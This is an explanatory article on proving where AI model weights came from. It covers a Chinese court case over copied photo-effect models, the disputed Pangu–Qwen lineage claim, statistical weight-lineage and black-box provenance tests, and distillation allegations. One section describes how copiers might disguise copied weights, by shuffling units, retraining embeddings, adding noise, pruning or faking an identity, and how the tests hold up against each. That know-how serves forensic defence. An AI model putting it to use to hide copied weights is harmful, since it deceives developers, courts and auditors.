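Government registers generally record a developer's own statement of who made a model. If a competitor disputes that statement, somebody has to compare the two models. A Chinese court has done this for models that produce a photo effect, and lineage tests do it statistically for language models.

### Two comic-book effects

On 15 June 2020 Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, introduced an effect that turns a user's photos and videos into a comic-book character. B612, a camera app run by Yiruike, added a similar effect on 4 August. Douyin sued Yiruike for copying its AI model and asked for more than 5 million yuan.

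The Beijing authorities' *Typical Cases on Technology and the Rule of Law* (2026) explains what technical experts found when they compared the two effects:

- The pictures matched in overall style, small facial details and flaws.
- The models matched closely in structure, resolution, activation functions (formulas that a model applies between layers) and the data in their convolutional layers, which detect patterns in small patches of an image.

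The shared flaws are particularly good evidence. Two teams aiming for the same style might both draw large eyes, but they would be less likely to make the same mistakes.

Yiruike replied that another company had independently developed the effect for it. The court required Yiruike to prove this, but Yiruike never produced adequate records of the development work, training data or adjustments. A district court awarded Douyin 1.5 million yuan (about $210,000) plus 100,000 yuan for costs, and the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld the decision on 31 March 2025.

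Douyin won under Article 2 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, the general ban that also decided DataTang's case, according to National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025). Douyin had trained the model on characters drawn by artists, paired with real-life data, and had repeatedly adjusted the result. The judges protected the model's structure and weights because Douyin had invested in them and gained users and income from them. OECD's *China's First AI Model Infringement Case* (2026) notes that the court did not find copyright infringement. Copyright protects original expression, so a copyright claim over the weights would have to identify a human author's choices in them. That is hard to do because training software sets the weights, and Article 2 does not require it.

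China's Supreme People's Court included the case in its list of typical cases in September 2025, which encourages other courts to follow it. The Beijing authorities also warn against applying unfair competition law too broadly, and say courts should accept similarities that come from public techniques or lawful improvements.

A hash logged by Douyin in June 2020 would have added little. The launch dates already showed whose effect came out first, and the hash probably wouldn't have matched Yiruike's file, because the two models were very similar but not identical. Yiruike needed a log more. If its contractor had logged checkpoints before 15 June, Yiruike could have shown that its model was well advanced before Douyin's effect became public, though this wouldn't have ruled out an earlier leak of Douyin's model. Since the court expected the later developer to prove independent work, honest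 developers have a good reason to log their training.

### Pangu and Qwen

On 30 June 2025 Huawei published the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts language model with 72 billion parameters, only some of which it uses for each word. Four days later, a group called HonestAGI posted a paper accusing Huawei of building the model from Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model from Alibaba. Developers can build a larger model from a smaller one by copying parts of the smaller model into it and continuing the training, a method called upcycling.

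Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, based the accusation on attention, the part of a language model that relates each word to earlier ones. Each layer has four attention matrices, or tables of weights. The comparison has three steps:

1. For each matrix, calculate the standard deviation, which measures how widely its numbers are spread.
2. Plot these values from the first layer to the last, which gives four curves per model, and rescale the curves so that only their shapes matter.
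3. Calculate the correlation between the two models' curves. A value of 1 means that they have the same shape.

The four correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927. Most pairs among the twelve models in the comparison scored between 0.3 and 0.7. zhangxinyue (2025) reported in TMTPost that the accusation also cited a notice in Huawei's published code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group".

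Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation the next day. It said it had developed the model independently and had not further trained another company's model, according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that the lab also said it had followed the relevant standards when using other open-source code. The paper later disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder found an archived copy.

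The statistic performed well on LeaFBench, a benchmark of models whose relationships are known. Zhang and Goldstein (2025) report in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* that it classified 99.6% of pairs correctly and detected 99.2% of related pairs at a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated ones.

But the benchmark has no models made by enlarging a smaller one (upcycling), which is how HonestAGI said Huawei made its model. HonestAGI did find strong similarities in one known case of upcycling, a Qwen model. Still, twelve models give only 66 pairs, a small sample for judging how unusual 0.927 is. Some pairs within the Qwen family reached about 0.9, and HonestAGI attributed the range of scores in that family to natural variation. The method also reduces a matrix of millions of numbers to a single value. If those values change gradually from layer to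 layer, two unrelated models could have similar curves simply because their developers made similar design choices.

The copyright notice suggests that Huawei reused some of Qwen's code, which is consistent with Huawei's statement. It doesn't show where the weights came from. In a February 2026 version of their paper, Zhang and Goldstein still listed Pangu Pro MoE among models "of unclear origin". Alibaba had released Qwen2.5-14B under a licence that lets others modify it, so if Huawei started from Qwen, the main offence would be its claim to have trained the model from scratch.

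With log entries for Pangu's random starting weights and then its early checkpoints, an auditor could have compared the earliest files with Qwen and found either no relationship or a clear one. To rule out a decoy, Huawei would also have needed attested or repeatable training steps connecting those files to the model it released. A log entry for Qwen would not have helped, because everyone agrees that Qwen is older.

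### How to test two sets of weights

A more rigorous test relies on the hidden units in a language model, which each compute one number within a layer and have no natural order. Developers start training from random numbers, so there is no reason to expect unit 5 in one model to resemble unit 5 in a separately trained one. But if somebody fine-tunes a copy of a model, the copy's unit 5 usually remains the closest match to the original's unit 5.

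Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, match each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other and compare the order of the matches with the original order. They measure the agreement with the Spearman correlation,

r = 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1)),

where h is the number of units and d is the difference between a unit's position and its match's position. If five units all match in order, every d is 0 and r is 1. Two unrelated models would do that by chance once in 120 times, because five units have 120 possible orders. Real layers have thousands of units, so a chance match is practically impossible.

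Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 models with the same design as Llama 7B and correctly identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible. One of the related models, Llemma, was a copy of Llama 2 that its developers had trained further on 750 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Llama 2 70B.

This test gives a p-value, the probability of seeing such strong agreement between unrelated models, which makes it more suitable for searching a large collection. A test that wrongly flags 1% of unrelated models is reasonable for checking one suspect, but using it to compare a new model with the two million on Hugging Face would produce about 20,000 false alarms. With a valid p-value, the searcher can set a far stricter threshold.

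### Disguising a copy

A copier who knows about the test can shuffle the hidden units after fine-tuning. The model still gives the same answers, but its units are no longer in the same order as the original's. Zhu and colleagues responded with a second test that uses two sets of numbers belonging to each unit. The model stops working unless both sets are shuffled in the same way, so the test matches the two models' units once with each set and checks whether the results agree. It still detected the relationship when Zhu and colleagues replaced any one of 32 layer components and retrained it from scratch. Unlike the first test's p-values, its p-values are not mathematically guaranteed, but they behaved as expected on 141 unrelated pairs of models.

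Zhang and Goldstein instead compare the models' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token in the vocabulary. They find the rotation that best aligns the two models' embeddings and calculate a score, c, for how closely it resembles a simple reordering of the numbers. They then estimate the p-value as

p = n! × e^(−c²/2),

where n is the length of each list and n! allows for every possible reordering.

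To test a disguise, the researchers replaced the embeddings of Qwen2.5-0.5B, for which n is 896, with zeros and trained the model with a different vocabulary. After 1.64 billion tokens, c was 94.5, for which the formula gives a number above 1, so the test did not detect the copying. After 3.28 billion tokens, c had risen to 179.6 and the p-value had fallen to about 10^−4750. Training with the rest of the model in place had evidently moved the new embeddings towards the old arrangement. A copier could therefore have evaded this test only by stopping the training early, and other tests could still have examined the remaining layers.

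Adding random noise works even less well. When Zhang and Goldstein added noise as large as the embeddings to Llama 3.2 3B, the score stayed above 99% of its maximum, but the model's result on a multiple-choice exam fell from 54% to 26%, about what guessing would achieve.

Pruning, or removing parts of a model to make it smaller, defeats some tests. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* reports that one older method detected almost no similarity after structured pruning, which removes whole units or layers. *AttnDiff* (2026) describes a method based on how attention responds to different inputs, which gave every pruned copy tested a score of at least 0.9879 out of 1. Thakur and Khoury recorded lower scores for pruned copies than for quantized ones, but even the lowest, 0.855, was well above the scores of unrelated models.

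Results like these mostly concern disguises that the researchers came up with themselves. Zhang and Goldstein accept that some combinations of changes might escape their method. *SELF* (2025) also describes how a copier could alter the weights to resemble an unrelated model, giving the copy a false identity. An investigator should probably run several different tests before accusing or clearing anyone.

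### Questions for a model behind a website

When a company keeps its weights secret, investigators can examine only the model's answers. In May 2024, two Stanford students and a colleague released Llama 3-V, a model that answers questions about images. Users noticed that it resembled MiniCPM, a Chinese model. Zhang and Goldstein explain that a test with rare ancient inscriptions helped to expose the copying, because Llama 3-V could give the corresponding modern Chinese characters. The MiniCPM team had labelled such characters itself and had not published them, so an independent model had little opportunity to learn them. In June, two of Llama 3-V's developers apologised and withdrew it.

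The admission settled the dispute. Without it, the developers could have argued that MiniCPM's team had picked questions to suit the answers. The team could have prevented that argument by logging a hash of the questions and answers before releasing its model and revealing the list only in a dispute. A hash of MiniCPM's weights would have been less useful, because the model's release date was already public and an altered copy would have had a different hash.

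Ordinary questions are less reliable, because models from different companies often answer alike. Zhu and colleagues found that two independently trained models gave outputs closer to Llama 2's than CodeLlama did, even though CodeLlama is derived from Llama 2. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) therefore also compares the suspect model with unrelated models, which serve as controls. If a suspect agrees with its alleged parent on 70 of 100 prompts, that is strong evidence of descent when unrelated models agree with the suspect on only 30, but weak evidence when they agree on 68.

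*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) detects copied models using the random order in which developers usually present training examples. A copied model tends to show stronger memorization of examples from late in the original's training, while an independent model's memorization can't depend on that order. The method has a provable limit on false accusations, provided that the accuser reports the true order. Without a log made during training, an accuser could search for an order that happens to incriminate the suspect.

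A company that knows it is under suspicion might well also detect or filter the test questions. *Stemma* (2026), another test that needs only a suspect model's answers, assumes that the provider doesn't do this.

### A copied model with the earlier log entry

Lineage tests and logs might seem to complement each other, since a test can show that two models are related and a log can show which came first. This works only if the real developer logged its model before anyone copied it. Suppose the following happens:

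1. In January a developer publishes its weights but doesn't log them.
2. In February a copier downloads them, shuffles the hidden units and logs the new file under its own name.
3. In March the developer discovers the copy and logs the original.

The hashes differ, so the log doesn't show that the two files are related. A lineage test reveals the relationship, but Zhang and Goldstein say their method can't yet reconstruct a family tree. If a judge relied on the log to decide which model came first, the copier would appear to be the maker. For a public model, the hosting site's upload record and other people's dated downloads should correct the mistake, but a secret model stolen before its release may have no such records.

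A log operator can't easily refuse copied models, because it has nothing to compare when an entry contains only a hash. If the operator also received the weights, it could run a lineage test against earlier deposits. Many matches would be legitimate, since people constantly publish fine-tuned versions of other models, so the operator would have to ask for the parent model's name and licence instead of rejecting every match.

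A developer's best protection may be to log a hash of the random starting weights on the first day of training and keep the file. Zhang and Goldstein trained small models (291 million parameters) on different data and found that those with the same starting weights remained detectably related. If this holds for larger models, a developer could later produce the starting file and show that the disputed model was trained from it. As with logged checkpoints, a copier might be able to fake the file but not the date its hash was logged.

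Starting weights can identify a file's origin even after the file has changed a great deal, but they would not help a developer if a competitor had copied only the abilities of the developer's model.

### Distillation

Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University did this in 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and produced 10,750 examples in two languages. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further on these examples.

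No hash would reveal that o1 was the teacher, because OpenAI's weights never left its servers and the student is a new file that contains none of them. Lineage tests on weights don't reveal it either, because this student's weights come from Qwen. Zhu and colleagues treat a student trained from its own random starting weights as independent of its teacher, and Thakur and Khoury used distilled students as examples of unrelated models. A result of "unrelated" therefore doesn't show that a developer didn't use a competitor's model.

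On 8 September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The companies are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* summarises some of the allegations:

- Moonshot took millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT models to improve its Kimi models.
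- Z.AI extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus.
- Companies used fraudulent accounts and resellers that hid where requests came from, and switched to another route when a provider blocked one.

The agencies said the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than government direction. None of the six companies responded to The Next Web's questions. China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and distillation "a common practice", including in the United States, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies (Associated Press (2026)).

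Distillation is not in itself illegal, and many developers distil their own models. The dispute is mainly about permission, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models. According to AsiaOne, a US official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one of several factors, including better engineering, algorithms and data.

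The strongest evidence in such cases is likely to come from the providers' account records. In February 2026 Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare. If a provider logged a daily tree head covering its customers' requests and its models' answers, it could later prove that it had not invented or edited any exchanges after logging them. It would still need evidence that a particular company controlled the accounts and trained a model on the answers.

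A log of the student's training data could provide the second part, if the developer was honest. The provider could ask whether certain answers were in the logged dataset, but the proofs that Meiklejohn and colleagues describe cover only exact documents. The Shanghai researchers' translated answers would not have matched OpenAI's originals. A developer hiding distillation could also leave the answers out of the logged dataset, and an outsider would need a verified record of the training to find the omission.
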